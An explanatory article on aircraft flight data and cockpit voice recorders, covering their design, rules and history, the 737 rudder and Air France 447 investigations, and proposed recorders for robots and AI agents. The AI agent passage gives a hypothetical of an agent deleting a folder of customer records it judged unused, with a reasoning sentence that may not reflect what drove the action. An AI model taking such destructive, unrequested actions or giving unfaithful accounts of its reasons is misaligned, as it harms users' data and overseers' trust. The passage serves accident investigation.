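# Flight data recorders and the proposed ethical black box for robots and AI

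## What a recorder does and how accidents are investigated

A flight recorder stores information about an aircraft's flight in a case built to survive a crash, so that investigators can find out why an accident or near miss happened. Large commercial aircraft carry two. The flight data recorder (FDR) stores measurements of the aircraft's motion, controls and systems, and the cockpit voice recorder (CVR) stores cockpit sound, including speech, radio and alarms. Most people know both as "black boxes". Since 2017 roboticists have proposed an equivalent for robots, the "ethical black box". Engineers are now designing similar recorders for AI agents, which are systems that use an AI model to pursue a task by taking actions through software tools.

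### The two recorders

The FDR collects readings from sensors and computers around the aircraft and writes them to memory. Each quantity it samples repeatedly, such as airspeed, rudder position or whether the autopilot is on, is called a parameter. The US Code of Federal Regulations lists 91 parameters in *Digital flight data recorders for transport category airplanes*, the last three of which apply only to the Boeing 737. Many aircraft record far more than the legal minimum. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Backgrounder* (2020) reports over 1,500 parameters for a new Boeing 737-800 and more than 2,800 for an Airbus A380.

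The recorder stores some parameters in pairs, such as the position of the pilots' controls and, separately, the position of the wing and tail surfaces those controls move. Suppose an aircraft's nose drops. If the control column moved forward and the elevator (the hinged tail surface that pitches the nose up or down) followed, investigators ask who or what moved the column. If only the elevator moved, they examine the machinery connecting the two.

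The sampling rate, the number of times per second that the recorder stores a parameter, varies widely between parameters. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Airplane Flight Recorder Specifications* (2012), the recorder stores vertical acceleration eight times a second, altitude and airspeed once a second, latitude and longitude every four seconds, and the altimeter's pressure setting every 64 seconds. The recorder can miss anything that happens between two samples. An aircraft approaching at 140 knots covers about 290 metres between one recorded position and the next, and a crew could change the altimeter setting and change it back within a minute without the change appearing in that parameter.

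The CVR has four channels. Three record the microphones of the captain, the co-pilot and any other crew. The fourth records a microphone, usually in the overhead panel between the two pilots, that picks up sounds from the whole cockpit, including engine noise, stall warnings, the landing gear moving, and clicks and pops. Investigators can often use such sounds to work out engine speed, airspeed and when something happened, according to *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)*, a guide from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents. A committee drawn from the NTSB, the regulator, the airline, the manufacturers and the pilots' union listens to the recording and transcribes it. Investigators can use radio transmissions to match the recording to the FDR's measurements, because the FDR logs when a pilot transmits and the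 CVR records what the pilot says.

### Surviving the crash

Designers protect the memory above all. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Data Recorder (FDR)*, recent recorders hold the memory chips on stacked boards inside a "crash-survivable memory unit" with no moving parts. The international standard, ED-112A, sets the tests, which the Transportation Safety Board of Canada lists: an impact of 3,400 g (3,400 times the acceleration of gravity), a crushing load of 5,000 pounds, a fire of 1,100 °C for an hour, another of 260 °C for ten hours, and the pressure 20,000 feet under the sea for 30 days. The impact lasts only 6.5 milliseconds in the NTSB's specification, but a deceleration of 3,400 g held for that long would stop an object moving at about 217 metres a second, not far below an airliner's cruising speed.

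US design rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) require the recorders to be mounted as far back in the aircraft as practicable and wired so that no single electrical failure outside them can disable both. The CVR must also have its own power source that lasts about ten minutes, in case the aircraft's supply fails.

Recorders are painted bright orange to make them easier to find. The rules also allow bright yellow, and they call for reflective tape to help with searches under water. According to Uniting Aviation's *Accident Investigations*, the radio beacon that guides rescuers to a crash on land does not work under water. Each recorder therefore carries a second beacon, a "pinger", that starts when it gets wet. It emits sound at 37.5 kHz, which is too high for humans to hear, so searchers use a special receiver. Older pingers ran for 30 days. In 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration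 (FAA) ended their production in favour of 90-day models, as the business aviation association NBAA (2015) reported.

A damaged recorder may still be readable. Technicians repair the memory unit and mount it on an undamaged recorder of the same model. If the unit is too badly broken for that, they read the chips one at a time and reassemble the data with the manufacturer's help.

### The overwriting loop

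Both recorders have a fixed amount of memory, so they work as an overwriting loop, in which the newest record replaces the oldest. The more data a recorder stores each second, the shorter the period it covers. A memory with room for 7,200 values covers two hours at one value a second, but only 15 minutes at eight values a second.

What survives depends on when the recording stops. Suppose a crew whose CVR has a two-hour loop narrowly misses another aircraft at 10:40, lands at 12:10 and switches off the power at 12:50. The recorder then holds only the sound from 10:50 to 12:50, so the near miss has been overwritten. If the aircraft had instead crashed at 10:41 and lost all power, the recorder would hold the sound from 08:41 to 10:41, including the minute before the crash. A 25-hour loop would keep the near miss until at least 11:40 the next day.

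A short loop can therefore preserve the sound of a crash but lose that of a narrow escape, because the survivors may not realise for some hours that anyone will want the recording. In July 2017 an Air Canada crew cleared to land on a runway in San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead, came down to 100 feet and passed over two waiting aircraft before climbing away. By the time the airline's officials understood how serious this was, the CVR had recorded over it. Investigators still identified several serious safety problems, but they had no direct evidence of what the crew perceived or how it made its decisions, according to the FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026). That rule extends the loop from two hours to 25 on newly built aircraft. The NTSB had listed 14 events between 2003 and 2018 in which recorders overwrote the sound, and it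 has investigated at least 14 more since.

The FDR already keeps 25 hours of data. US rules require it to run from the start of the take-off roll to the end of the landing roll, while the CVR runs whenever the aircraft has power. When an airliner stands at the gate with its systems on, the CVR therefore keeps recording over the audio from the last flight.

### What an investigation is for

The international rules for investigating aircraft accidents are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, first adopted the Annex in 1951. Under the current edition, ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024), the "sole objective" of an investigation is to prevent accidents and incidents, not to apportion blame or liability. This kind of inquiry is called a safety investigation,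 and any court case or disciplinary proceeding must be separate from it. Each state must also assign its investigations to an authority that is independent of its aviation regulator.

A cause is defined as an action, omission, event or condition that led to the accident, and naming one does not assign fault. A contributing factor is anything whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe. An investigator can therefore list a pilot's slow reaction alongside a confusing display and an inadequate training course, without ranking them by guilt.

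A practical reason for the separation is that people may stop talking to investigators if they expect them to pass their words to a prosecutor. ICAO therefore protects cockpit recordings and witness statements. A state may release them for other purposes only if a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to the current investigation and future ones. Courts can still obtain a recording under that test, but the public may not hear the audio at all.

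*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) lists three questions for investigators to answer: what happened, why it happened, and what must change so that it does not happen again. ICAO's format for a final report follows the same order, with factual information first, then analysis and conclusions, then safety recommendations. The analysis may draw only on information documented in the factual part, so a reader can trace each conclusion back to its evidence.

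Flight recorders take up one of the 19 headings in that factual part. Others cover the wreckage, the weather, medical findings, fire, tests, and the management of the organisations involved. Investigators visit the scene where they can, examine the wreckage and take statements from witnesses. The NTSB calls the recorders "one of many tools". Suppose an FDR shows, to the second, when one engine lost thrust. Investigators may then find a cracked fan blade in the wreckage and a missed inspection in the maintenance records. They may also learn from an interview that the hangar was short of staff that month, which the recorder could not have shown.

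Winfield and colleagues connect this approach to the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents. A safe system has several layers of defence, such as alarms, training, management and regulation. Every layer has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Investigators look for holes in every layer, and most of the layers are outside the cockpit.

### Machines that decide

From 26 November 2026, the rules in the 2024 edition of Annex 13 apply to remotely piloted aircraft that hold a certificate or fly under an operator's authorisation. The evidence in investigations of these aircraft includes the pilot's ground station and the data link to the aircraft. A person still makes the decisions in remotely piloted flight, but a robot or AI agent makes many of its own, so investigators have to ask many of the questions about the machine that they used to ask about the crew.

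A robot has sensors, such as cameras and microphones; a controller, the computer and software that select its actions; and actuators, such as motors, that carry them out. Winfield and colleagues imagine a robot that helps an elderly woman live at home. A neighbour finds her collapsed on the floor and the robot wandering about. The robot should have called for help but didn't. The neighbour can't tell from the scene whether the camera missed the fall, the camera captured it but the controller misclassified her as asleep, or the controller ordered the call but the connection failed.

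A record of sensor data and commands would partly tell them apart. If the controller was at fault, the record would show that it received clear data about the fall but sent no command to call for help. To learn that the controller had classed her as asleep, investigators would also need a record of its internal state, which is what a system holds or computes between its inputs and its actions. In a robot, that might include its map of the room, the labels it has given to objects and people, and its current goal.

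An AI agent has the same three parts in another form. Its inputs are instructions, files, web pages and the results of its earlier steps. A model, usually a language model, takes the place of the controller. Tool calls, which are requests to run a program, query a database or use another service, take the place of actuators. The agent's transcript is the time-ordered record of its inputs, written reasoning, tool calls and outputs. The written reasoning that a language model produces before it answers or acts is called the chain of thought. An ordinary transcript does not include the model's internal state, which consists largely of activations, the numbers that the neural network computes while it processes an input.

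An agent told to free up space on a company's server might delete a folder of customer records. The transcript would contain the order, the list of folders, a sentence of reasoning that this one looks unused, the delete command and the server's confirmation. This is arguably better evidence of what happened than an FDR provides, since it is the full text and not a set of samples. The sentence about the unused folder may also explain why the agent deleted it, but the model generated that sentence as it generates any other text, and the computation that led to the deletion may have depended on something the sentence leaves out. Investigators have to treat the sentence as evidence about the reason and check it against everything else, roughly as they do with a pilot's remark on the CVR.

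Aviation records have long shown what a system did without explaining why. The US list of parameters includes "computer failure", which is recorded as "fail" or "normal" every four seconds for the critical flight and engine controls. Investigators can learn from it that a computer failed, and when, but not what it was computing. Likewise, the FDR stores how hard pilots pushed the controls and the CVR stores what they said, but neither stores what they believed. Sometimes even the pilots' actions are uncertain, which is why NTSB's *Install Crash Resistant Recorders* calls for video cameras in the cockpit.

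More data narrows this gap but does not close it. Under ICAO's definition, a contributing factor is something without which the accident would have been less likely. A recorder cannot store what would have happened without that factor, so investigators have to use other methods, such as tests, simulations and comparison with other flights. With a machine, unlike a pilot, they can also use replay, which means running the system again on its recorded inputs to reproduce or examine what it did. An investigator could give the server agent the same order and the same folders, change one folder's name, and see whether it still deletes the customer records. This test requires the complete inputs and the same version of the model. It may also require more than one run, because language models commonly choose their words partly at random.

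## How flight recorders became compulsory and why they came to record more

### The first recorders

Engineers used flight recorders on test flights before anyone fitted them to airliners. In 1939, François Hussenot and Paul Beaudouin built a photographic recorder at the French flight test centre in Marignane. A small mirror tilted as altitude, speed or some other quantity changed, and the beam of light it reflected drew a curve on a moving strip of film. French test centres used the design into the 1970s. It did not suit airlines because film cannot be erased and reused, so ground crews would have had to keep replacing it.

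The case for recorders on airliners came from crashes that left no witnesses. Between May 1953 and April 1954 three de Havilland Comets broke up in the air, one near Calcutta and two off Italy, killing all 99 people on board. The Comet was the first jet airliner. None of the three carried a recorder, and British investigators had to raise much of one from the sea bed. They also put another Comet's cabin in a tank and pumped water in and out of it to imitate the pressure changes of thousands of flights, until the metal cracked from fatigue.

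David Warren, a fuel chemist at the Aeronautical Research Laboratories in Melbourne, helped investigate the Comet airliner crashes in 1953. He had seen a miniature voice recorder at a trade show, and realised that if a passenger had been carrying one, investigators might have found it in the wreckage and heard what went wrong. He set out the idea in a 1954 report, *A Device for Assisting Investigation into Aircraft Accidents*, and had a working prototype by 1957. It recorded speech and instrument readings on magnetised steel wire and overwrote the oldest data, so it could run flight after flight without attention.

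Australia's civil aviation authorities saw little immediate use for Warren's device, and pilots there objected to a microphone in the cockpit. The pilots had some reason to object, since an airline could have used the recordings to discipline them, and the protections that ICAO now gives cockpit recordings did not yet exist. In 1958 Sir Robert Hardingham, the secretary of the British Air Registration Board, saw the prototype while visiting the laboratory and arranged for Warren to demonstrate it in Britain. A British firm then made a version in a fireproof, shockproof case, called the "Red Egg" for its shape and colour.

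Australia made recorders compulsory only after a crash of its own. On 10 June 1960 a Fokker Friendship of Trans Australia Airlines flew into the sea while trying to land at Mackay, Queensland, killing all 29 people on board. The board of inquiry could not establish the cause and recommended that airliners carry recorders. Australia then became the first country to require cockpit voice recorders.

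### Five traces on metal foil

The United States had moved sooner on flight data. In 1957 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then made the country's air safety rules, required a data recorder by July 1958 on every airliner that weighed more than 12,500 pounds and flew above 25,000 feet. In practice the rule applied mainly to the new jets. The board had adopted similar rules in the 1940s but withdrew them because airlines could not get suitable recorders.

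In the recorders of 1958, needles scratched altitude, airspeed, heading and vertical acceleration into a strip of metal foil, with a fifth trace for time. Investigators could use these traces to work out roughly where an aircraft went and how hard it was jolted, but not whether its wings were level, what its engines were doing or what position its controls were in. If an airliner dived, the foil looked much the same whether a pilot had pushed the nose down or a part in the tail had failed.

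Voice recorders followed in the 1960s. The FAA required turbine-powered airliners to carry one by July 1966, and pressurised airliners with four piston engines by January 1967. The recorder had to keep the last 30 minutes of sound. Britain phased in its own requirement for data recorders from 1965.

The US rules then required aircraft types that the FAA approved after September 1969 to carry digital recorders that captured more parameters, while older types could keep foil recorders. The requirement depended on when the FAA approved the type, not when the individual aircraft was built, and manufacturers can keep building and updating a successful type for decades. The FAA approved the Boeing 737 in 1967, so the 737-300, a derivative that Boeing introduced in the 1980s, still fell under the requirements for older types.

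The FAA's *Flight Recorders and Cockpit Voice Recorders* (1987) called for digital recorders and more parameters, but it still set the lowest requirements for older designs. Under the rules in force in 1994, types approved before October 1969 had to record 11 parameters by May 1995. Newer types, and any airliner built after May 1989, had to record 17, and airliners built after October 1991 had to record 31.

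### Two Boeing 737s and a missing parameter

On 3 March 1991 United Airlines flight 585, a Boeing 737, was turning onto its final approach to Colorado Springs in gusty wind. It suddenly yawed (swung its nose sideways) and rolled to the right, pitched down and hit the ground about ten seconds later, killing all 25 people on board. On 8 September 1994 another 737, USAir flight 427, was levelling out of a left turn near Pittsburgh in clear weather when it flew into the turbulent wake of a Boeing 727 ahead. It yawed and rolled to the left, stalled and crashed, killing all 132 people on board.

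According to the NTSB's *Uncontrolled Descent and Collision With Terrain* (1999), its report on flight 427, the two recorders stored these parameters:

| Parameter | United 585 | USAir 427 |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude, airspeed, heading, radio transmit button | Once a second | Once a second |
| Vertical acceleration | 8 times a second | 8 times a second |
| Pitch angle, fore-and-aft acceleration | Not recorded | 4 times a second |
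| Roll angle, control column position | Not recorded | Twice a second |
| Four engine measurements | Not recorded | Once a second |
| Control wheel and rudder pedal positions | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| Rudder, aileron and spoiler positions | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| Sideways acceleration | Not recorded | Not recorded |

The rudder is the hinged panel on the tail fin that swings the nose left or right. Pilots control it with pedals, and a hydraulic actuator moves it. An automatic system, the yaw damper, also makes small rudder corrections without moving the pedals.

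United 585's recording showed the heading swinging sharply right as the aircraft began to drop. A sudden rudder movement could have caused that, but so could a rotor, a rolling tube of air that forms downwind of mountains. Investigators compared the recording with those of other aircraft that had flown through similar vortices. Those recordings showed a brief false rise in altitude and odd airspeed readings, but flight 585's showed neither. Investigators also had some reason to suspect the rudder, because pilots had twice reported it moving by itself in the week before the crash. But fire had damaged the rudder's actuator too badly for them to test it whole, and the one kind of rudder reversal they knew of could not have happened with the parts in its valve. The NTSB's *Uncontrolled Collision with Terrain for Undetermined Reasons* (1992) did not identify a cause.

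The investigators of flight 427 found another way for the rudder to reverse. A valve in the actuator uses two slides, one inside the other, within a fixed housing to direct hydraulic fluid. They jammed the outer slide to the housing a little off centre and then moved the valve's input quickly. The inner slide travelled too far, and the rudder moved opposite to the command. Flight 427's valve would stall or reverse with the outer slide stuck only 12% of its travel from neutral in one direction, compared with 38% for a new valve.

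An NTSB investigator who tried a simulated jam in a parked 737 pressed the left pedal and felt it push steadily back against his foot, however hard he pressed. With a mild jam, the reversal ended when he stopped pushing, but the NTSB thought a pilot whose aircraft was rolling over would probably keep pressing. It also found that a slide could jam without leaving any obvious physical evidence, so the wreckage could not show whether one had.

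### Working out where the rudder had been

Boeing's engineers tried to calculate the rudder position from what the recorder did store. They drew smooth curves through the heading, pitch and roll readings, worked out how fast each was changing, and then how fast that rate was itself changing. Newton's laws gave them the forces needed to produce those motions, and an aerodynamic model of the 737 gave the control positions that would produce the forces. For yaw, a simplified version of the calculation is

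*I* × *a* = *R* + *W* + *S*

where *I* is the aircraft's resistance to turning, *a* is the acceleration of its heading, *R* is the turning effect of the rudder, *W* is that of the wake, and *S* is that of everything else. The recorder helped only with *a*. To find *R*, the engineers had to estimate *W*, and nobody had measured the wake.

Even *a* was uncertain, because the recorder stored the heading only once a second. If three readings in a row are 100°, 98° and 94°, the turn has sped up from about two degrees a second to about four, but the rudder could have moved either abruptly between readings or gradually. Different ways of estimating the headings between readings gave different rudder movements, and the calculation magnified any noise in the data.

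The NTSB therefore preferred to work forwards from an assumed set of control movements. Its investigators ran these through a computer simulation of the aircraft, compared the result with the recording, and adjusted the movements until the two matched. This avoided much of the trouble with gaps, but it required other assumptions. With the first model of the wake, a match required the pilot to turn the control wheel all the way at only 15° of bank. The investigators judged this an excessive response and altered the wake model until a smaller turn fitted. The reconstruction therefore depended partly on a view of how pilots behave, which was also the point in dispute. The investigators also could not determine from the match how hard the pilot had pressed the pedal, because a force of 400 pounds falling to 200 fitted very well, and so did one of about 70.

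By the end, everyone seemed to agree that the rudder had gone fully left, as US Airways noted in a submission summarised in AVweb's *USAir 427*. They disagreed about whether a pilot had put it there. Boeing proposed that the crew turned the wheel right to counter the wake, pressed the left pedal as the aircraft began to roll back, and held it down. It pointed to four incidents in which startled 737 crews had briefly crossed their controls in this way. The NTSB answered that those crews had all kept control. Flight 427's pilots would have had to hold the wrong pedal down for at least ten seconds, with the horizon in plain view, while the aircraft rolled further left.

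The voice recorder provided the best evidence about the pedals. At about the moment the rudder moved, the first officer's microphone picked up a soft grunt, then louder grunting about a second later. One speech specialist thought he was struggling with a control that resisted him unusually hard. The control column was moving freely and the captain made no sounds of strain, so the two men were probably not fighting each other for the controls. The investigators could explain the louder grunts only by a pedal that would not go down.

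This argument is reasonable, but it relies heavily on a few seconds of sound. The FAA told the NTSB in 1998 that nothing in testing or in service showed that a reversal had ever occurred, and that tests had failed to produce a lasting jam by any realistic means. Boeing, in AVweb's summary, called the flight data "inadequate to prove definitive events", which was fair whichever side was right. A third event strengthened the NTSB's case. In June 1996 Eastwind Airlines flight 517, another 737, suddenly yawed and rolled near Richmond, Virginia, but its crew kept control and landed safely. The NTSB concluded that the rudder had moved right when the captain commanded left.

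The NTSB adopted its report on flight 427 in March 1999, four and a half years after the crash. By then it had held two public hearings, run simulations, conducted flight tests in wake turbulence and tested parts from dozens of aircraft. It found that a jammed valve had "most likely" reversed the rudder. In 2001, ten years after flight 585 crashed, the NTSB gave that crash the same probable cause.

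A recording of the rudder's position would have made most of the reconstruction unnecessary, but a recording of the pedals' position might not have settled the argument. In a reversal the pedals move with the rudder, so when a pilot presses the right pedal, it rises and the left one goes down. On a graph of pedal position, that could look much like a pilot pressing the left pedal. Only a measurement of force would clearly distinguish the two. The NTSB came to regard the forces that pilots apply to the controls as critical data, especially on the 737.

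### The dispute over cost

A better recorder helped investigators with an accident that happened less than two months after USAir 427. On 31 October 1994 an ATR-72, a twin-propeller airliner, rolled out of control near Roselawn, Indiana. Its recorder held about 115 parameters, so investigators could narrow the problem early on to the ailerons, the panels on the wings that roll an aircraft. The NTSB issued urgent recommendations within days.

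In February 1995 the NTSB sent the FAA an urgent request to have every US airline's 737 record sideways acceleration, the pilots' control inputs and the positions of the main control surfaces by the end of that year. The FAA agreed with the aim but called the timetable "extremely aggressive" and said it would ground many aircraft at great expense. NTSB staff visited a maintenance base and found that the industry's estimates assumed mechanics would have to remove the rear lavatories to run wires from the tail. Using existing openings lower down would save 150 hours of labour, and the staff thought the work would fit into four or five overnight stops.

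During the Eastwind 517 incident in June 1996, the aircraft's recorder still did not store the positions of the rudder or its pedals. The NTSB wrote to the FAA that the flight could easily have become the third fatal 737 crash with too little data to explain it.

The FAA proposed a rule in July 1996 and published it a year later as *Revisions to Digital Flight Data Recorder Rules* (1997). Airlines and manufacturers objected at length. ATR estimated that the changes would cost $100,000 for each of its aircraft. Fairchild, which made small commuter aircraft, pointed out that aircraft with 10 to 19 seats had no history of unexplained accidents. It argued that the rule might make them less safe by diverting money from better uses. Piedmont Airlines complained that two unsolved crashes did not justify one requirement for everybody. Airbus and others wanted permission to calculate some values from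 existing data instead of recording them directly.

The objection about small aircraft is partly reasonable, and the FAA conceded that the benefits might not be immediate and that recorders do not prevent accidents by themselves. It replied to Piedmont that because nobody knew the cause of the 737 crashes, nobody could be sure that other types were safe from it. It also rejected Airbus's proposal because calculated values may depend on too many variables to establish a probable cause. The USAir 427 investigation, still under way at the time, supports the FAA on that point. The main US pilots' union wanted the rule sooner, with three years to comply instead of four. Pilots had been much less receptive to Warren's recorder, but it stored what they said, which a data recorder does not.

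The rule required existing airliners to record at least 18 parameters by August 2001. Those built after 18 August 2000 had to record 57, and those built after 19 August 2002 had to record 88. The last of the 88 was the force that pilots apply to the wheel, column and rudder pedals. The FAA exempted a few older models, including the Twin Otter and the Lockheed Electra, and its *Digital Flight Data Recorder Requirements* (2003) exempted more.

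The NTSB welcomed the longer list but objected to the dates and to how little the FAA required for older aircraft. It had some evidence that airlines could have moved faster. Southwest began upgrading its older 737s in July 1996, a year before the final rule, and spent an extra $70,000 per aircraft on equipment that would let it add parameters later. Other airlines waited longer. In February 1999 a 737 flown by Metrojet had another upset in flight, and its owner did not plan to upgrade the recorder until March 2001.

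Later that year the FAA took up the NTSB's request for more data from 737s. It issued the final rule, *Revisions to Digital Flight Data Recorder Regulations for Boeing 737 Airplanes*, in December 2008. The three added parameters cover the yaw damper's commands, whether the damper is on, and the state of the standby rudder system. Investigators can use them to distinguish rudder movements commanded by the damper from uncommanded ones.

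In both the Mackay and 737 cases, investigators could not explain an accident, and a recommendation and then a rule followed. The rule comes last because an airline must pay a known amount for a sensor now, while the sensor is useful only if the aircraft crashes in a way it would help explain. Before United 585, an engineer who wanted a rudder sensor on every 737 would have had no such crash to cite.

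### What recorders must store now

These are the present US minimums for large turbine-powered airliners:

| Date of manufacture | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Up to 11 October 1991 | 18, or 22 if the aircraft already had a unit that gathers and digitises flight data |
| After 11 October 1991 | 34 |
| After 18 August 2000 | 57 |
| After 19 August 2002 | 88 |

Boeing 737s built after 18 August 2000 must also record the three rudder parameters. An old airliner can still fly legally while recording about a fifth as many parameters as a new one must.

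European Union rules require a large modern airliner to record whatever investigators need to determine accurately its flight path, speed, attitude (pitch and bank), engine power, configuration and operation. Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency contains the detailed lists. Turbine aircraft under 27 tonnes that received their first certificate of airworthiness before June 1990 need to record only time, altitude, airspeed, vertical acceleration and heading, the same five quantities that needles scratched on foil in 1958.

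ICAO's standards, in Annex 6 to the Chicago Convention, call for recording 78 parameters on aircraft over 5,700 kg that received their first certificate from 2005 onwards, and 82 on new designs submitted for approval from 2023. Many of these parameters apply only if the aircraft's systems or crew already use the data, so a given aircraft may record fewer.

Regulators have also had to address the quality of the data recorded for each parameter. In November 2001 the tail fin of an American Airlines Airbus A300 broke off over New York after the rudder had swung from side to side, and 265 people died. The flight recorder did have a rudder parameter, but a computer on the aircraft smoothed the signal before it was recorded. This blurred the rapid movements investigators needed to see, and they again had to reconstruct what the rudder had done. The FAA's *Revisions to Cockpit Voice Recorder and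 Digital Flight Data Recorder Regulations* (2008) raised the sampling rate for some parameters on newer aircraft. The FAA's *Filtered Flight Data* (2010) banned the smoothing of certain signals unless the operator can show how to recover the original values accurately.

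## Air France 447: reconstructing a crash from its recorders

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic in the early hours of 1 June 2009. All 228 people on board died, nobody saw the crash, and the crew sent no distress call. The recorders lay on the seabed for almost two years, so investigators at first had to work without them. The main account is *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French authority that investigates air accidents.

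### Evidence without the recorders

The last radio exchange with the crew was at 01:35 UTC, and the aircraft soon left radar coverage. Controllers in Brazil, Senegal and Cape Verde spent hours asking one another whether anyone had heard from it. They often lost contact with aircraft over that part of the ocean, so the silence did not alarm them at first. The first formal alert went out at 08:22, and the first search aircraft took off at 11:04, nearly nine hours after the crash.

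Air France already had some evidence from the fault reports that an A330's computers automatically send to the airline during flight, so that mechanics know what to repair. Between 02:10 and 02:15 flight 447 sent 24 of these messages and one report of its position. At 05:17 an officer at the maintenance centre, who knew of similar cases in which aircraft had flown through storms, said the problem seemed to be in the Pitot probes. These forward-facing tubes measure the pressure of the oncoming air, which the aircraft's computers compare with the pressure of the surrounding air to calculate airspeed.

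The messages listed faults but not the aircraft's movements or the pilots' actions. Investigators misread at least one message, thinking the crew had switched the flight displays to a different mode, but the FDR later showed that the crew had not.

From 6 June the French and Brazilian navies collected about 1,000 pieces of floating debris. Cabin fittings from nose to tail and on both sides were crushed vertically. Part of the floor was bent upwards and the ceiling above it downwards. Three oxygen-mask containers had deformed while shut, so the cabin had not lost pressure. Marks from the flap mechanism showed that the flaps were retracted. The tail fin was floating by itself, but the breaks at its base came from upward loads, so it had probably not come off in the air the way an American Airlines A300's did in 2001. The bodies had compression fractures of the spine, consistent with a violent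 upward blow to people in their seats.

Investigators could therefore tell that the aircraft had hit the water intact, nose up and falling fast, and that its measured airspeeds had disagreed. But they could not tell how an airliner in level cruise had ended up falling belly-first within five minutes. It might have stalled, for example, or a storm might have thrown it out of control.

The BEA also studied 13 flights on which other A330s and A340s had temporarily lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise. The autopilot disconnected on all 13, but the aircraft stayed within their safe limits and the crews later re-engaged it. The loss of reliable readings was therefore not enough to explain the crash. The BEA's *Interim Report n°2 on the accident on 1st June 2009* covered the investigation up to 30 November 2009, when neither recorder had been found.

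### The search of the seabed

The aircraft had sent its position every ten minutes, for the last time at about 02:10. The wreck could have been anywhere within 40 nautical miles of that point, an area of more than 17,000 square kilometres. Some of the seabed there is mountainous, with depths ranging from 700 to 4,300 metres.

In June 2009 ships towed two US Navy listening devices through the area to find the recorders' underwater beacons. The devices passed fairly close to the wreck on 22 and 23 June, about three weeks after the crash, but detected no signal, although the beacons should have run for at least 30 days. Searchers then had to look for the wreckage itself with sonar. They covered about 1,100 square kilometres that summer and nearly 6,300 in April and May 2010 without finding it.

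The BEA then reviewed the search with oceanographers and statisticians, and decided to cover every unexplored area systematically, starting within 20 nautical miles of the last known position. On 2 April 2011, sonar images from an underwater vehicle showed a patch of debris about 600 metres long and 200 metres wide. It lay 3,900 metres down, only 6.5 nautical miles from the last known position. The search vehicles took about 85,000 photographs, which investigators joined into a map before sending down a remotely operated vehicle to begin the recovery.

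On 1 May the recovery team raised the FDR's memory unit, and the next day they found the CVR. Technicians in France dried the FDR's memory board in an oven for 36 hours and read it without trouble. The CVR was harder to read because two of its components had cracked and two more were damaged. The technicians replaced them, but the first copies of the sound were a few dozen seconds too short and did not end with the crash.

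The fault was in the CVR's pointers, the stored numbers that mark where the recording starts and ends. Because the recorder overwrites its oldest sound in a loop, the newest sound can sit in the middle of the memory, next to the oldest, and playback with the wrong pointers will start in the wrong place. The BEA read each chip separately, worked out the correct pointers and put the sound back in order. By 15 May investigators had about 1,300 parameters and the full two hours of sound. They synchronised the two recordings to within about a tenth of a second by lining up the alarms.

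### From cruise to stall

The captain left the cockpit for a rest at 02:01:58. The copilot in the right-hand seat was flying, and a second copilot, who had more than twice as many flying hours, took the captain's seat. They were crossing a belt of tropical storms near the equator. At about 02:08 they turned 12 degrees left, probably to avoid weather on the radar.

Shortly after 02:10, ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes. A blocked probe measures too little pressure, so the computers calculate too low a speed. In an example the BEA gives for a similar A330 flying at 35,000 feet with an airspeed of 272 knots, the displayed speed would be only 97 knots. The displayed altitude would also be about 300 feet too low, because the computers use the speed to correct the altitude.

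Flight 447's computers detected that the speed readings had fallen or disagreed, and disconnected the autopilot. They also switched to "alternate law", a different set of rules for turning the pilots' stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. This removed the usual protection that keeps the aircraft from stalling even if a pilot holds the stick fully back.

This is the sequence in the two recordings:

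| Time (UTC) | Altitude | Flight data | Cockpit voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | 35,000 ft | Autopilot disconnects; pilot flying moves his stick left and back | "I have the controls" |
| 02:10:16 | Climbing | Large roll inputs; nose rises to 11° | "We've lost the speeds" |
| About 02:10:30 | About 37,000 ft | Nose-down inputs, but the climb continues | Second copilot asks him to descend |
| 02:10:51 | About 37,500 ft | Continuous stall warning starts; full thrust, nose-up inputs | Second copilot is calling the captain |
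| About 02:11:10 | About 38,000 ft, the highest point | Nose-up inputs continue; the speeds agree again | Call signals to the captain's rest area |
| 02:11:42 | About 35,000 ft | Falling at 10,000 ft a minute; stall warning stops seconds later | Captain returns |
| 02:12:02 | About 31,000 ft | Engines near idle; nose-down inputs about 15 seconds later | "I have no more displays" |
| 02:13:32 | Nearing 10,000 ft | Both pilots move their sticks about 15 seconds later | Pilot flying calls out the altitude |
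| 02:14:28 | Sea level | Nose 16° up, falling at 10,912 ft a minute | Recording stops |

The climb cost the aircraft speed that it could not spare. At that height its engines could not sustain such a climb, which reached 7,000 feet a minute, so it gained height by giving up speed, as a ball does when someone throws it upwards. If thrust and drag cancel out, the speed *v*₂ after a climb of height *h* is

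*v*₂² = *v*₁² − 2*gh*

where *v*₁ is the starting speed and *g* the acceleration of gravity. An aircraft cruising at 237 metres a second would slow to about 196 after climbing 3,000 feet.

A wing's lift depends partly on its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air. A slower wing needs a larger angle to hold the aircraft up, but beyond a certain angle it stalls, meaning that the air stops flowing smoothly over it and much of the lift disappears. Flight 447's angle of attack was about 6 degrees when the continuous stall warning started, 16 degrees at the top of the climb and over 40 degrees when the captain came back. The aircraft hit the water with its nose above the horizon, moving down about as fast as it was moving forward.

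To recover, the pilot flying had to push the nose down soon. The BEA thought that by about 02:12, only a very determined crew who understood the situation could perhaps have regained control.

### Why the stall warning stopped

The A330's stall warning is a synthetic voice repeating "stall", followed by a cricket-like sound. Under alternate law it starts when the highest valid angle of attack passes a threshold, which is lower at higher speeds. In normal cruise the angle of attack is only about 1.5 degrees below that threshold. The angle sensors need enough airflow to work, so when all three measured airspeeds fall below 60 knots, the system treats the angle readings as invalid and the warning stops. The designers did this to prevent false alarms, and it is reasonable for an aircraft flying normally.

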